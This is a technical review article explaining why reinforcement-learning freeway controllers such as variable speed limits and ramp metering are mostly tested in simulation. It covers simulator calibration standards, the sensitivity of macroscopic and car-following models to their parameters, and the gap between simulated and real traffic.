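# Why Few Reinforcement-Learning Traffic Controllers Have Been Tested on Real Freeways

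## Freeway traffic control and learning in simulation

Freeway traffic control adjusts how fast vehicles travel on a freeway and how many may enter it, in response to current traffic. Road agencies use it to prevent crashes and reduce delay on roads they cannot easily widen. Most systems in service follow fixed rules that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to replace those rules with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns a control rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

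Nearly all research on reinforcement learning (RL) for freeway control has been done in simulation. *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) counted RL papers on transport in major journals and conferences from 2010 to 2021, and its percentages imply a total of about 374. That total includes papers on taxis, buses, self-driving cars and city signals, so the freeway share is much smaller. *An Overview of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Variable Speed Limit Control* (2020) identifies 12 studies, and the ones it describes all ran in simulation. Road trials are scarce even for controllers that involve no learning. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 21 strategies, only one of which had been tested on a real road. *Real-World Deployment and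 Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier RL work on speed limits and found none that had been deployed on a real highway before the system it describes, on Interstate 24 near Nashville.

### What a controller can change

A freeway carries more vehicles per hour as it fills up, until the number of vehicles per mile reaches the critical density. Beyond that, congestion appears and each added vehicle lowers the flow. Once a queue has formed at a bottleneck, the bottleneck also discharges fewer vehicles per hour than it did before, which is called the capacity drop. A controller that prevents the queue can therefore save time without new lanes.

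Some queues also move upstream, against the direction of driving. These bands of slow traffic, called stop-and-go waves, travel at 10 to 20 km/h, according to figures that He and colleagues collected. A wave can keep its shape for tens of kilometres, and the traffic leaving it can flow at up to 25% below the road's capacity. Every driver who meets one brakes, crawls and accelerates again, which wastes time and fuel and raises the risk of a crash.

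Variable speed limits (VSL) are speed limits on electronic signs that change with traffic conditions. They are meant to improve safety by slowing drivers in steps upstream of a queue, so that fewer reach its tail at full speed. They are also meant to reduce delay. If a sign slows traffic some distance before a bottleneck, vehicles bunch up there and fewer reach the bottleneck each minute. In effect, the controller creates a mild, adjustable bottleneck upstream to keep the real one from breaking down. This works only if enough drivers obey, and the field evidence is less encouraging than the theory. Araab, Ahmadi and Basiri (2026), in *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control*, cite road data in which advisory speed signs made traffic more stable but barely changed capacity.

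Ramp metering uses a traffic light on the on-ramp to release vehicles at a controlled rate, so that the merge stays below critical density. Its main benefit is less delay on the freeway itself, but it creates a queue on the ramp. If the metering is too strict, the waiting drivers can lose more time than everyone else gains.

A newer idea is to control a few vehicles within the traffic. In jam-absorption driving, a single vehicle slows down well before it reaches a stop-and-go wave, holding back the traffic behind it so that fewer vehicles enter the wave. Other schemes use more vehicles, which smooth the flow behind them by driving at a steadier speed than a human would. He and colleagues mention a ring-road experiment in which 4.5% of the vehicles did this. Less braking and re-accelerating should save fuel, which was the main hope behind the 100-vehicle experiment near Nashville in 2022.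 The effect depends on traffic conditions. In a simulation by Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues (2018), summarised in the 2020 overview, controlling 10% of the vehicles raised the throughput of a bottleneck by about 25% in heavy traffic, but in lighter traffic the same controller did worse than no control.

### One sign, one decision

To apply RL, a researcher first writes the traffic problem as a Markov decision process. This has five parts:

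- a set of states $S$, the possible traffic conditions;
- a set of actions $A$, such as the speeds a sign can post;
- a transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the chance that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads to state $s_{t+1}$;
- a reward function $R$, which scores each step with a number $r_t$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the traffic got there. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and in recent work it is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

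$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, as Noaeen, Naik and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning in Urban Network Traffic Signal Control*, and with $\gamma = 1$ a distant reward counts as much as an immediate one. The choice of $\gamma$ matters on a freeway because a speed limit takes minutes to have its effect. If the controller decides every 30 seconds, a reward five minutes away counts for about 35% of its value when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 90% when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

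In the design by Zhang and colleagues, each sign's controller receives five numbers every 30 seconds. Two come from the roadside sensor assigned to the sign: the average speed of traffic, and the occupancy, which is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor. The next two are the same measurements from the next sign upstream. The fifth is the speed just set for the next sign downstream. The program rescales all five to between 0 and 1 and feeds them to the network, which outputs a speed of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

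Suppose the downstream sign has chosen 40 and traffic near this one is starting to slow. During training, the choice earns a reward with three weighted terms:

$$r_t = w_a r_t^{a} + w_s r_t^{s} + w_m r_t^{m}.$$

The adaptability term $r^a$ penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term $r^s$ favours limits that step down smoothly toward the tail of a queue, and the mobility term $r^m$ favours a high limit when traffic allows one. Posting 70 here would probably score poorly on the first two terms, and posting 30 would gain nothing on the third, so 50 is a plausible choice. Traffic then moves for another 30 seconds and the sensors supply a new state. The training algorithm uses many such steps to adjust the network's weights so that choices with good returns become more likely. The reward is used only during training, and the finished policy maps five numbers to a speed.

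The three terms are proxies that a program can compute at every step, rather than direct measures of travel time or crashes. A policy can only be as good as the proxies its designers chose.

A freeway has many signs, and each one affects the traffic at neighbouring signs. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) treats every sign as a separate controller in a shared environment. Zhang and colleagues use the same network for every sign and set the signs in order, starting with the one farthest downstream, so that each decision can take the downstream neighbour's setting into account.

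### Why the learning happens in a simulator

An RL program can only discover that an action is good by trying it. A common method is to take a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise take the action that looks best so far. At the start, the program has no good basis for judging which action is best, so its choices are close to random. On a real road, that would mean a speed-limit sign jumping from 70 to 30 and back to 60 within two minutes, in front of drivers at full speed. *An Overview of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Variable Speed Limit Control* gives this danger as the reason for training in simulation. Simulation experiments in *Leveraging reinforcement learning for dynamic traffic control* (2023), a survey of the field, also estimate that learning by random exploration in live traffic would cause large delays.

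The other obstacle is the amount of experience that training requires. Wu, Tan and Ran (2018), whose work the 2020 overview describes, trained a controller that sets a separate speed limit for each lane at one Californian bottleneck. Training one controller took 150 simulated days of 18 hours each, or 2,700 hours of traffic. Training versions with four different rewards, plus two simpler learners for comparison, took about 900 days in all. They then tested every controller on the same 50 simulated days, which would be impossible on a real freeway because nobody can repeat the same day's traffic with a different controller.

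A policy trained in a simulator still relies on a model of traffic. Researchers often call RL "model-free" because the controller needs no explicit equations for how traffic behaves, but the simulator that generates its training data uses such equations. The experiments in *Leveraging reinforcement learning for dynamic traffic control* show that the performance of a policy trained beforehand depends heavily on the simulator's accuracy. *A physics-informed reinforcement learning-based strategy for local and coordinated ramp metering* combines historic data from a real road with synthetic data to keep an inaccurate simulator from limiting the policy, though the evidence that this method works also comes from a microscopic simulator.

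### The usual study, and the I-210 example

A typical study models a few miles of freeway with one bottleneck, often the merge at an on-ramp. The simulator is usually microscopic, moving each vehicle by rules for following, lane changing and route choice. Some studies use a macroscopic simulator, which treats traffic as a fluid with a density and a flow. More careful researchers calibrate the simulator, adjusting its settings until its output matches measurements from the road. After training a policy in the simulator, researchers test it there with fresh random variation and compare the total travel time with the time under no control or a simple rule.

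The gains in simulation vary widely. Among the studies in the 2020 overview, Wu, Tan and Ran cut total time by about 3%, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) cut travel time at a bottleneck by 51%. These results should not be ranked against each other because the studies differ in road, traffic demand and simulator. The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Walraven, Spaan and Bakker (2016) reduced total time by about 30% relative to no control, but their policies did not beat the best fixed speed limit, which an ordinary sign could display.

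*Expert Level control of Ramp Metering based on Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Belletti, Haziza and colleagues, 2017) set a harder test. It simulated 33 km of Interstate 210 in southern California, with 29 on-ramps, and compared the learned policies with ALINEA, the standard feedback rule for ramp metering. ALINEA adjusts the inflow from a ramp to bring the local traffic density to a target that an engineer has set. The study dates from the early years of deep RL, which uses many-layered neural networks, and its algorithms are now old.

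The simulator, BeATS, is macroscopic, and traffic experts had calibrated it on real data. It divides the freeway into 167 cells of 200 metres. The network receives each cell's traffic density, the number of vehicles waiting on its on-ramp if it has one, and a marker for an off-ramp. The network sets 29 metering rates every 32 seconds, and its reward is the number of vehicles that flowed out in that interval. Each run covers four hours from noon, with the peak between 3 and 4 p.m.

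Belletti and colleagues trained two versions. In plain deep RL, all the ramps share one set of weights, so the same rule applies everywhere. Their new variant, mutual weight regularization, gives each ramp its own weights in the last layer but penalises large deviations from a common reference. Each ramp's controller can then adapt to local features, such as a missing lane, and still learn from what happens at the other ramps.

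| Controller | Total vehicle-hours | Saving against no metering |
|---|---|---|
| No metering | 11,085 | – |
| Plain deep RL | 10,617 | 468 (4.2%) |
| Deep RL with mutual weight regularization | 10,575 | 510 (4.6%) |
| ALINEA | 10,514 | 571 (5.2%) |

Plain deep RL came within 1% of ALINEA on total time, so it is fair to say it performed about as well. The gap is wider when comparing the time saved by metering. Plain RL achieved 82% of ALINEA's saving in vehicle-hours, and the new variant achieved 89%. Belletti and colleagues quote 96% for the variant, which matches their other measure, vehicle-miles travelled. They give one total per controller, with no spread across repeated training runs, so the difference of 42 vehicle-hours between the two learned versions is hard to interpret.

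Both ALINEA and the learned policies had advantages in simulation that they would not have on a real freeway. ALINEA used the simulator's exact parameter values, so its target density was correct by construction. The learned policies were tested on the same simulated freeway they had trained on. Belletti and colleagues present their method as control without calibration. Nobody had to give the network the critical density, but the network inferred it from a simulator that experts had already calibrated. The experiment ranks the controllers on BeATS but does not establish how they would rank on the actual I-210, where the critical density is uncertain and sensors fail.

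He and colleagues make the same objection to an older controller that set speed limits by predicting traffic with a mathematical model. Its developers first tested it in a simulation based on the same model, which amounts to assuming perfect prediction. A learned policy contains no explicit forecast, but if it is trained and tested in the same simulator, any error in the simulated drivers is present in both stages and cannot show up in the score. Testing in a different environment is a well-known remedy, but *Leveraging reinforcement learning for dynamic traffic control* finds that only a few studies do this. In research on city signals, *Sim2Signal* (2026) concludes that results without any change between training and evaluation "say little about deployment".

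This design is still in use. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) tests a policy that combines ordinary traffic measurements with the positions and speeds of a few connected vehicles. The tests use one simulated bottleneck and one pattern of demand. According to the paper, the results do not establish that the policy would transfer to another road layout, other driving behaviour or other sensors, and the tests include neither communication delays nor measurement errors.

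## Building and calibrating a freeway simulation

Simulation software comes with general rules for how vehicles move. To model a particular freeway, an analyst has to describe the road, estimate how many vehicles want to use it and when, and adjust the simulated drivers until queues form where and when they do in reality. Wunderlich, Vasudevan and colleagues (2019) explain how to do this in *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III*, the current microsimulation guidelines of the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US government's highway agency. They wrote for engineers comparing road projects, but a policy trained in a simulator depends on the same work.

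### Road, counts and demand

The analyst first draws the freeway as a chain of links, which are stretches of uniform road. Links meet at nodes, where the road changes, such as at a merge or a lane drop. Each link needs a length, a number of lanes and a design speed, and some programs also accept gradient and curvature. Drawings, maps and aerial photographs supply most of this information, and a site visit should confirm it.

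Some inputs that appear to describe road geometry control how simulated drivers behave. Wunderlich and colleagues give the example of a warning sign a quarter of a mile before an off-ramp. In some simulators, vehicles start moving toward the exit lane when they reach the sign. If most real drivers start moving over somewhere else, the analyst has to move the simulated sign there.

The next step is to collect sensor data, preferably for a full year, in intervals of 15 minutes or less. Counts, travel times, weather and crash reports should all cover the same dates. The analyst then compares neighbouring counters. If their counts differ by more than 10% and no ramp lies between them, one counter is probably wrong. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest the 10% threshold but do not present it as a rule.

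When a queue forms, a counter at the bottleneck records how many vehicles got through, not how many arrived. Suppose 2,000 vehicles per lane arrive in an hour and the bottleneck passes 1,800. An analyst who enters the counted 1,800 as the demand gets a simulation without a queue. To avoid this, analysts should start counting before congestion forms and continue until it has cleared.

Many simulators also need an origin-destination table, which lists the number of trips between each pair of entry and exit points in each time interval. Regional planning agencies have such tables, but their zones are usually too coarse and their data often date from the last census, so analysts adjust them to match recent counts. Many different tables can fit the same counts, because a freeway with 10 entrances and 10 exits has up to 100 pairs, while counters on the ramps give only 20 totals. Matching number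 plates or tracking phones gives better tables, but plate surveys are expensive.

### Drivers and the bottleneck

A freeway simulation needs values for drivers' following distance, reaction time, the smallest gap they will accept when changing lanes, and many other parameters. An analyst can measure some of these on the road, such as the time between successive vehicles, but others, such as drivers' willingness to let someone merge, are practically impossible to observe. The software supplies default values for all of them, but Wunderlich and colleagues warn that a model running on defaults is not calibrated. Drivers' compliance with posted speeds is also a parameter, and it matters a great deal when designing variable speed limits.

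Before changing any driver parameters, the analyst looks for mistakes in the network. A good check is to run the model almost empty and follow single vehicles. If one brakes for no visible reason, that link probably contains an error. A second run at half the normal demand should usually show no congestion. If the analyst skips these checks, calibration can hide a mistake. For example, a model with a missing lane can still produce the right flow if its drivers follow each other unrealistically closely.

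Calibration can involve hundreds of parameters, and correcting the simulation at one location often makes it less accurate at another. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the parameters that determine how many vehicles can get through a bottleneck, adjusting those that apply to the whole network before making local corrections. The analyst then adjusts demand and route choice.

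Bottleneck capacity is very sensitive to following behaviour. If vehicles pass a point every 2.0 seconds on average, a lane carries 3,600 / 2.0 = 1,800 vehicles per hour. At 1.9 seconds it carries about 1,895, so cutting the average interval by a tenth of a second raises capacity by about 5%.

The calibration target is a real day rather than an average one, because averaging a day with a crash and a day without one produces a medium-sized jam that never happened. Under the 2019 guidelines, modelers group days with similar demand, weather, incidents and travel times, then choose from each group the day closest to the group's average. They make a separate variant of the model for each group. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), in *Section 3: Calibration Criteria Calculations Example*, asks for at least 100 days of data to form the groups.

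### When a model counts as calibrated

A widely used test compares the modelled hourly flow $M$ with the counted hourly flow $C$:

$$\text{GEH} = \sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}} .$$

GEH stands for Geoffrey E. Havers. The formula combines absolute and relative error, so a difference of 50 vehicles counts for more on a quiet ramp than on a busy freeway. In TxDOT's *13.5.2.3 Throughput*, a value below 3 is an acceptable fit, 3 to 5 is acceptable on local roads, and above 5 is unacceptable.

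If the model gives 1,850 vehicles per hour for a lane and the counter gives 1,650, the squared difference is 40,000, so GEH is the square root of 80,000 / 3,500, or about 4.8. That passes the common threshold of 5, although the modelled flow is 12% too high. It fails the Texas standard of 3 for freeways, but a modelled flow of about 1,774, which is 7.5% too high, would pass.

Near capacity, an error of this size determines whether a queue forms. Suppose the bottleneck can pass 1,750 vehicles per lane per hour. The real traffic, at 1,650, flows freely, but the model has 1,850 arriving. After an hour, the 100 vehicles in each lane that could not get through would fill about half a mile even if they stood almost bumper to bumper. The capacity drop then makes the simulated queue longer still. A policy trained in this model would learn to manage a jam that does not occur on the real road.

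GEH also depends on whether the analyst uses flow per lane or for the whole roadway. TxDOT applies it to flow per lane. If all four lanes of a freeway have the error above, the model gives 7,400 vehicles and the counters record 6,600, so GEH for the whole roadway is 9.6. The model clearly fails on that total, although it passes for each lane with the same percentage error.

FHWA's 2004 guidelines used GEH together with hourly flows and travel times, and fitted the model to an average day. According to TxDOT's *13.5.2.4 FHWA Traffic Analysis Toolbox, Volume III (2019) Requirements*, the 2019 edition replaced GEH with four tests that follow traffic through the day. The analyst applies them to at least one measure of travel time or speed and at least one measure of the bottleneck. Let $c_r(t)$ be the value observed on the representative day in interval $t$, $s(t)$ the simulated value, and $\sigma(t)$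 the standard deviation across the days in the group. With $T$ intervals and $N$ days, the typical difference between the representative day and the others is

$$E = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T}\sum_{i \neq r}\sum_{t} \left|c_r(t)-c_i(t)\right| .$$

The model has to meet all four conditions in a single run:

- 95% of the simulated values lie within $1.96\,\sigma(t)$ of $c_r(t)$, with one miss allowed if there are fewer than 20 intervals.
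- Two-thirds of them lie within $\sigma(t)$, including two critical intervals. For travel times, these are the worst interval and the next worst that is not adjacent to it.
- The average absolute error is at most $E$.
- The average error, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out, is at most $E/3$.

Wunderlich and colleagues work through an example from an invented city, with 12 similar mornings of 17 intervals each. One simulated travel time falls outside the wide band, which the first test allows. Fourteen of the 17 lie in the narrow band, including both critical ones. The average absolute error is 1.1 minutes, within the limit of 1.84. But the simulated trips are on average 1.0 minute too long, above the limit of 0.61, so the model fails. The analyst has to change the parameters and repeat all four tests, because a correction can make the model fail a test it had passed.

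These tests are better suited to control research than GEH because they check when congestion starts and ends, but they are still loose compared with the effects that researchers hope to find. In the example, $E$ is about 7% of a 25-minute trip, while the learned metering policies that Belletti and colleagues tested on the simulated I-210 saved 4 to 5% of total time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because two controllers running in the same simulator share many of its errors, which partly cancel when a researcher subtracts one result from the other. Errors in how traffic responds to the controller do not cancel, and the acceptance tests barely check for them because they compare the model with traffic under the existing control.

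Calibration should end with validation, which TxDOT's *13.5 Calibration* defines as a comparison with data that the analyst did not use for fitting. For a simulation that will test a controller, data from a period when the control was different, such as the weeks before a ramp meter came into service, would be more informative than data from another ordinary weekday.

### Different parameters, same counts

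A model can match every count and still be wrong about the road. The problem is easiest to see in METANET, a macroscopic model that many control researchers use. It divides a freeway into segments and tracks the density, average speed and flow in each, not single vehicles. In one time step, the density of segment $\ell$, in vehicles per kilometre per lane, changes by

$$\Delta\rho_\ell = \frac{\delta}{L\,\lambda_\ell}\left[\,q_{\ell-1} + r_\ell - \frac{q_\ell}{1-\beta_\ell}\,\right],$$

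where $\delta$ is the length of the time step, $L$ the segment's length, $\lambda_\ell$ its number of lanes, $q$ the flow, $r$ the inflow from an on-ramp and $\beta$ the share of traffic leaving at an off-ramp. This is bookkeeping, since vehicles that enter and do not leave must still be there. A second equation moves the speed toward an equilibrium value that depends on density,

$$V(\rho) = v_{\text{free}} \exp\left[-\frac{1}{a}\left(\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{cr}}}\right)^{a}\right],$$

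and corrects it for the speed of traffic arriving from upstream and the density ahead. Here $v_{\text{free}}$ is the speed on an empty road, $\rho_{\text{cr}}$ the critical density and $a$ a number that sets the shape of the curve.

Flow per lane is density times speed, and it peaks at the critical density, so capacity is $\rho_{\text{cr}}\,v_{\text{free}}\,e^{-1/a}$. With a free speed of 120 km/h, a critical density of 37.5 vehicles per km and $a = 1.4$, capacity is about 2,200 vehicles per hour. A critical density of 30.2 with $a = 2$ gives the same capacity. Both sets of parameters can produce any steady flow up to 2,200, so vehicle counts alone cannot distinguish them, although speed measurements would help.

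If an engineer sets the target density of ALINEA, the standard ramp-metering rule, at 37.5 when the true critical density is 30.2, the controller holds the freeway in mild congestion, at a flow about 5% below capacity. A learned policy can also hold the freeway in congestion, because it learns the simulator's critical density during training.

Chan, Raghavan and Wu (2026), in *Open-Source METANET Calibration for Reproducible Freeway Traffic Macroscopic Simulation*, ran into this problem with artificial data. They generated traffic with known parameters, then used a program to find parameters that reproduced it. The average error was only 0.12%, but the parameters differed from the ones that had generated the data. They also warn that the same calibration can end at slightly different parameters on different computers, because tiny rounding differences change the course of the search.

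Missing ramp data make calibration even harder. Ramp counters are often absent or unreliable, so Chan and colleagues estimate ramp flows and road parameters together from sensors on the main lanes. The fit depends heavily on the estimated ramp flows. On one morning of I-24 data, holding them constant over the hour raised the speed error from 28% to 64%. But a slowdown near a merge can come from many vehicles entering or from a stretch of road with low capacity, and a program that can adjust both has some freedom in how much of the slowdown it attributes to each. Ramp metering would work well if entering vehicles caused the slowdown, but less well if low capacity did.

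The data have a similar gap for speed limits. If the signs showed 70 mph throughout the measurement period, the data contain no information about how drivers react to a 40 mph limit. Analysts have to assume a compliance rate, and the model will match the counts equally well whatever rate they choose.

### Small errors at the entrance

A calibrated model can also be unstable. In *Dynamic Gradient-Based Calibration for Robust and Accurate Traffic Macrosimulation*, Raghavan, Hickert and colleagues (2026) fitted METANET to westbound traffic on I-24 near Nashville from 8 to 9 a.m. on 30 November 2022, when roadside cameras recorded clear stop-and-go waves. The model covered 5.6 km in 14 segments, each with its own parameters. The researchers then added random noise to the number of vehicles entering the stretch and ran the model 1,000 times at each noise level.

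With 1% noise in the inflow, the stop-and-go waves almost vanished in the worst of the 1,000 runs. The inflow ranged from about 1,000 to 6,000 vehicles per hour, so 1% is only 10 to 60 vehicles, and the noise averaged out to zero over the hour. Real counters can easily be off by that much. A researcher testing a wave-suppressing controller in this model could credit the controller when a sensor error had made the waves disappear.

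*On the Input Sensitivity of METANET Models* (Hickert, Raghavan and Wu, 2026) explains the effect with a stability analysis. It calculates how a small disturbance in uniform traffic, slightly above the critical density, changes as it passes from one segment to the next. With one realistic set of parameters, slow disturbances grow by up to 58.5% per segment, and at that rate they are about ten times larger after five segments, while with another realistic set, disturbances of every frequency shrink. The calculation holds only for small disturbances around that one traffic state, so it shows how errors can grow but does not predict the error on a given road.

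The proposed remedy is to let the parameters change over time. There is a physical argument for this, since drivers follow other cars differently in rain or low sun. In experiments by Raghavan and colleagues, refitting every 15 minutes made the model 48% more accurate than the fixed version when there was no noise, and it kept its accuracy with up to 5% noise. With very short refitting intervals, the model followed the original data closely but failed badly once noise was added.

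Hickert and colleagues support the remedy with a mathematical upper bound on how much a small input error can change the model's total error. The bound is lower for time-varying parameters, mainly because they fit the original data better, and a fit with more freedom can never be worse than a fixed one. In the paper's I-24 case, which uses the same hour of traffic, the bound stays lower over the whole range of input errors they considered. This evidence is limited because a smaller upper bound does not mean that the error itself is smaller. They also refitted every 10 seconds, far more often than the one-minute interval that was already too short in the earlier noise experiments, and did not include a controller in the I-24 case.

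Time-varying parameters create another problem for control research. If capacity appears to fall at 8:15, the cause may be sunlight or the queue that formed at 8:10. If the queue was the cause, a good controller would have prevented both the queue and the drop in capacity, but a model with fixed parameters for 8:15 will show the drop anyway. Testing the fitted parameters on another day would show whether they describe the road or only that morning. The I-24 experiments measure the fit on the same hour of data that was used to set the parameters, which is not validation by TxDOT's definition.

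### What it costs, and what automation saves

Published estimates of the effort are scarce, and neither of the two discussed here gives a price. The clearest figure comes from the invented city in the FHWA guidelines, where Wunderlich and colleagues estimate 800 to 1,200 staff hours over 15 months, or five to seven months of full-time work for one person. The estimate covers the whole study, including the comparison of two improvement plans and the final documentation, but assumes that a model of the corridor already exists and only needs updating. TxDOT's *4.4.3 Level of Effort* gives each task's share of the effort and notes that on large models a difference of a few percentage points can mean hundreds of hours.

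There is also no fixed interval for recalibrating a model. Wunderlich and colleagues say that a model calibrated several years ago needs new demand data and recalibration, and that the analyst should check whether its geometry and signs are still correct. Many agencies probably don't do all of this. The draft *Transportation System Simulation Manual* cites worldwide surveys that found engineers lacked the time, money, expertise and guidance to calibrate properly.

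Automated calibration reduces part of the work. Chan and colleagues' open-source program needs only data from the main lanes. It reproduced the visible pattern of stop-and-go waves on I-24, with average speed errors of 27% and 28% on two mornings. On a stretch of Interstate 5 in California, the speed error was 5%, but flow and density were each off by more than 25%, partly because the program gives speed 20 times as much weight. These errors are averages over 10-second steps, which is a much stricter test than using hourly counts. Raghavan and colleagues ran their calibrations on a laptop, so computing power is not the obstacle.

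Someone still has to describe the lanes, locate the ramps, find the broken sensors and fill the gaps in the data, which is much of the labour. METANET has far fewer parameters than a microscopic simulator, which models how each driver follows, merges and chooses a lane, so a method that works for METANET may not work for a microscopic simulator. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Raghavan and colleagues report how many staff hours their methods save. Wunderlich and colleagues accept automated routines as an aid, provided the analyst still runs the acceptance tests.

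A digital twin, a simulation updated with live sensor data, would in principle remove the need for occasional refitting. The 15-minute method looks like a step toward one, but it works offline. It chooses parameters for each 15-minute block using measurements from that block and the next five minutes, which a live system would not yet have. It is unclear whether a freeway twin would cost an agency less than periodic recalibration, because the twin adds sensors and software that need maintenance.

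RL researchers can also skip most of this work. In *MARVEL*, Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023) trained the speed-limit policy they planned to deploy on I-24 in a commercial microscopic simulator. They modelled seven miles of the freeway and kept the simulator's default car-following parameters. They set the compliance rate at 5% because they believed few local drivers would obey the limits. They chose an inflow of 1,850 vehicles per lane for the first hour because it was high enough to cause congestion, and halved it for the second. This model does not meet the FHWA guidelines' definition of a calibrated model.

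The shortcut is easier to defend for the I-24 policy because two of its three reward terms concern posting low limits in slow traffic and lowering them in steps as drivers approach a queue. What the policy learns about both applies wherever the queue forms. That defense wouldn't apply to a policy meant to keep a bottleneck just below capacity, because it has to learn what the capacity is. Even for the I-24 policy, the size of any benefit measured in the simulator depends on default driver behavior and an assumed compliance rate.

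## Where simulated traffic differs from real traffic

Calibration compares a simulation with traffic under the existing control, so it barely tests how drivers would respond to a new controller. The controller's benefit depends on those responses and on whether one driver's braking spreads to the cars behind. Both are determined in a simulator by its rules for how drivers follow other cars, change lanes and obey signs, and quite different rules can fit the same average counts and speeds.

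### How braking spreads

A car-following model sets the acceleration of each simulated vehicle. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), published in 2000, is the most cited of the classic ones, according to Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*. It comes with SUMO, a free microscopic simulator that many RL researchers use. Its rule for acceleration is

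$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0+\max\left(0,\; vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the gap the driver wants, and $\Delta v$ how fast the gap is closing. The driver has a preferred speed $v_0$ on an empty road, a desired time gap $T$, a minimum gap $s_0$, a maximum acceleration $a$ and a comfortable braking rate $b$. The exponent $\delta$, often 4, sets how early the driver eases off when approaching $v_0$.

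A driver travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with $T = 1.2$ s and $s_0 = 2$ m has a desired gap of 26 m behind a car at the same speed. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 1.5$ m/s², the desired gap increases to about 72 m if the car ahead is 5 m/s slower, and the driver brakes hard.

In steady traffic, acceleration and closing speed are both zero, so the terms in the square brackets cancel and $a$ drops out of the equation. Two simulators that differ only in $a$ therefore have the same gap and flow at every speed. Calibrating on steady traffic cannot distinguish them, but they can react very differently when someone brakes.

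*Theoretical vs. Empirical Classification and Prediction of Congested Traffic States* (2009) gives the condition under which small disturbances fade. Write $f$ for the acceleration rule, and $f_s$, $f_v$ and $f_{\Delta v}$ for how strongly it responds to the gap, the driver's own speed and the closing speed. Then

$$f_s \le f_v\left(f_{\Delta v}+\tfrac{1}{2}f_v\right).$$

In traffic that barely moves, $f_s = 2a/s_0$, $f_v = -2aT/s_0$ and $f_{\Delta v} = 0$, so the condition becomes $a \ge s_0/T^2$. For the driver above, the threshold is about 1.4 m/s².

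Suppose the first car in a crawling queue speeds up and slows down slightly every 11 seconds. In a linear approximation of the model with $a = 0.8$, this fluctuation grows by about 10% with each following car and is seven times as large by the twentieth. With $a = 2.0$, it shrinks by about 8% per car, to a fifth of its original size by the twentieth. A higher $a$ scales up every response in the formula, so the simulated driver adapts sooner and overshoots less.

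The threshold changes with speed. At about 40 km/h, *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (2016) puts it near 1.1 m/s² for drivers who keep a 1.6-second gap. For one set of freeway parameters, the 2009 paper finds that traffic is stable at every density if $a$ is at least 1.68, but that waves can grow even before the road reaches capacity if $a$ is below 0.95. Zhou and colleagues call values above 1.5 realistic and note that such values produce no waves under nearly all plausible settings. Depending on which plausible value a researcher chooses, the simulated freeway may have waves that die out by themselves or many waves for a controller to suppress.

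Waves also grow differently in IDM than in real traffic. Zhou and colleagues summarise experiments in Hefei, China, with lines of 25 and 51 cars, in which speed fluctuations grew quickly over the first few cars and then levelled off. In IDM, they grow slowly at first and then faster. A policy trained on IDM could learn that it has time to react to a small disturbance, when in real traffic much of the growth has already happened.

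Part of the cause is that IDM drivers are perfectly consistent. Versions of the model with random variation reproduce the observed pattern, and *Stochastic factors and string stability of traffic flow* (2022) shows that randomness can create waves in traffic that is stable in the deterministic model. But He and colleagues found that researchers test most wave-suppression strategies in deterministic or aggregate models. Some of these models are too stable to show the breakdowns that imperfect human driving causes.

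### Simulated waves and recorded ones

Camera recordings from I-24 near Nashville allow a direct comparison between simulated and real traffic. In *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from recordings of about 600,000 vehicles over ten days. They ran automatic calibration methods in SUMO without the usual manual tuning. On the full four-mile stretch, even the best result did not reproduce stop-and-go waves well enough to study them. This finding rests on a visual comparison of speed maps, because the working paper gives scores only for its smallest case.

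That case is a 1.3 km road with an on-ramp and 400 vehicles. The "real" traffic was also simulated, so a near-perfect match was possible in principle. Two methods had vehicle-count errors of 3.6 and 3.7 vehicles, but their speed errors were 18% and 5%. With SUMO's default settings, the speed error was 40%. A version of IDM fitted to individual trajectories had a speed error of 33% and worse counts than the default, so fitting single drivers carefully does not guarantee accurate traffic. Methods that adjusted more kinds of parameters did better. Hickert and colleagues also consider some technical parameters important that papers rarely report, such as the simulator's time step. By default, SUMO sets drivers' reaction time equal to the time step, which is one second.

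Simulated waves can also travel at the wrong speed. *Improving the Intelligent Driver Model by Incorporating Vehicle Dynamics* (2024) calibrated several car-following models in SUMO and then created waves by briefly closing a road. Most of the waves moved upstream faster than the 15 to 20 km/h typical of real ones. The researchers had fitted the models to inner-city driving, which may explain the error. Wave speed matters for the timing of speed limits because a wave takes a little over three minutes to cover the half-mile between two signs at 15 km/h, but less than two at 25 km/h.

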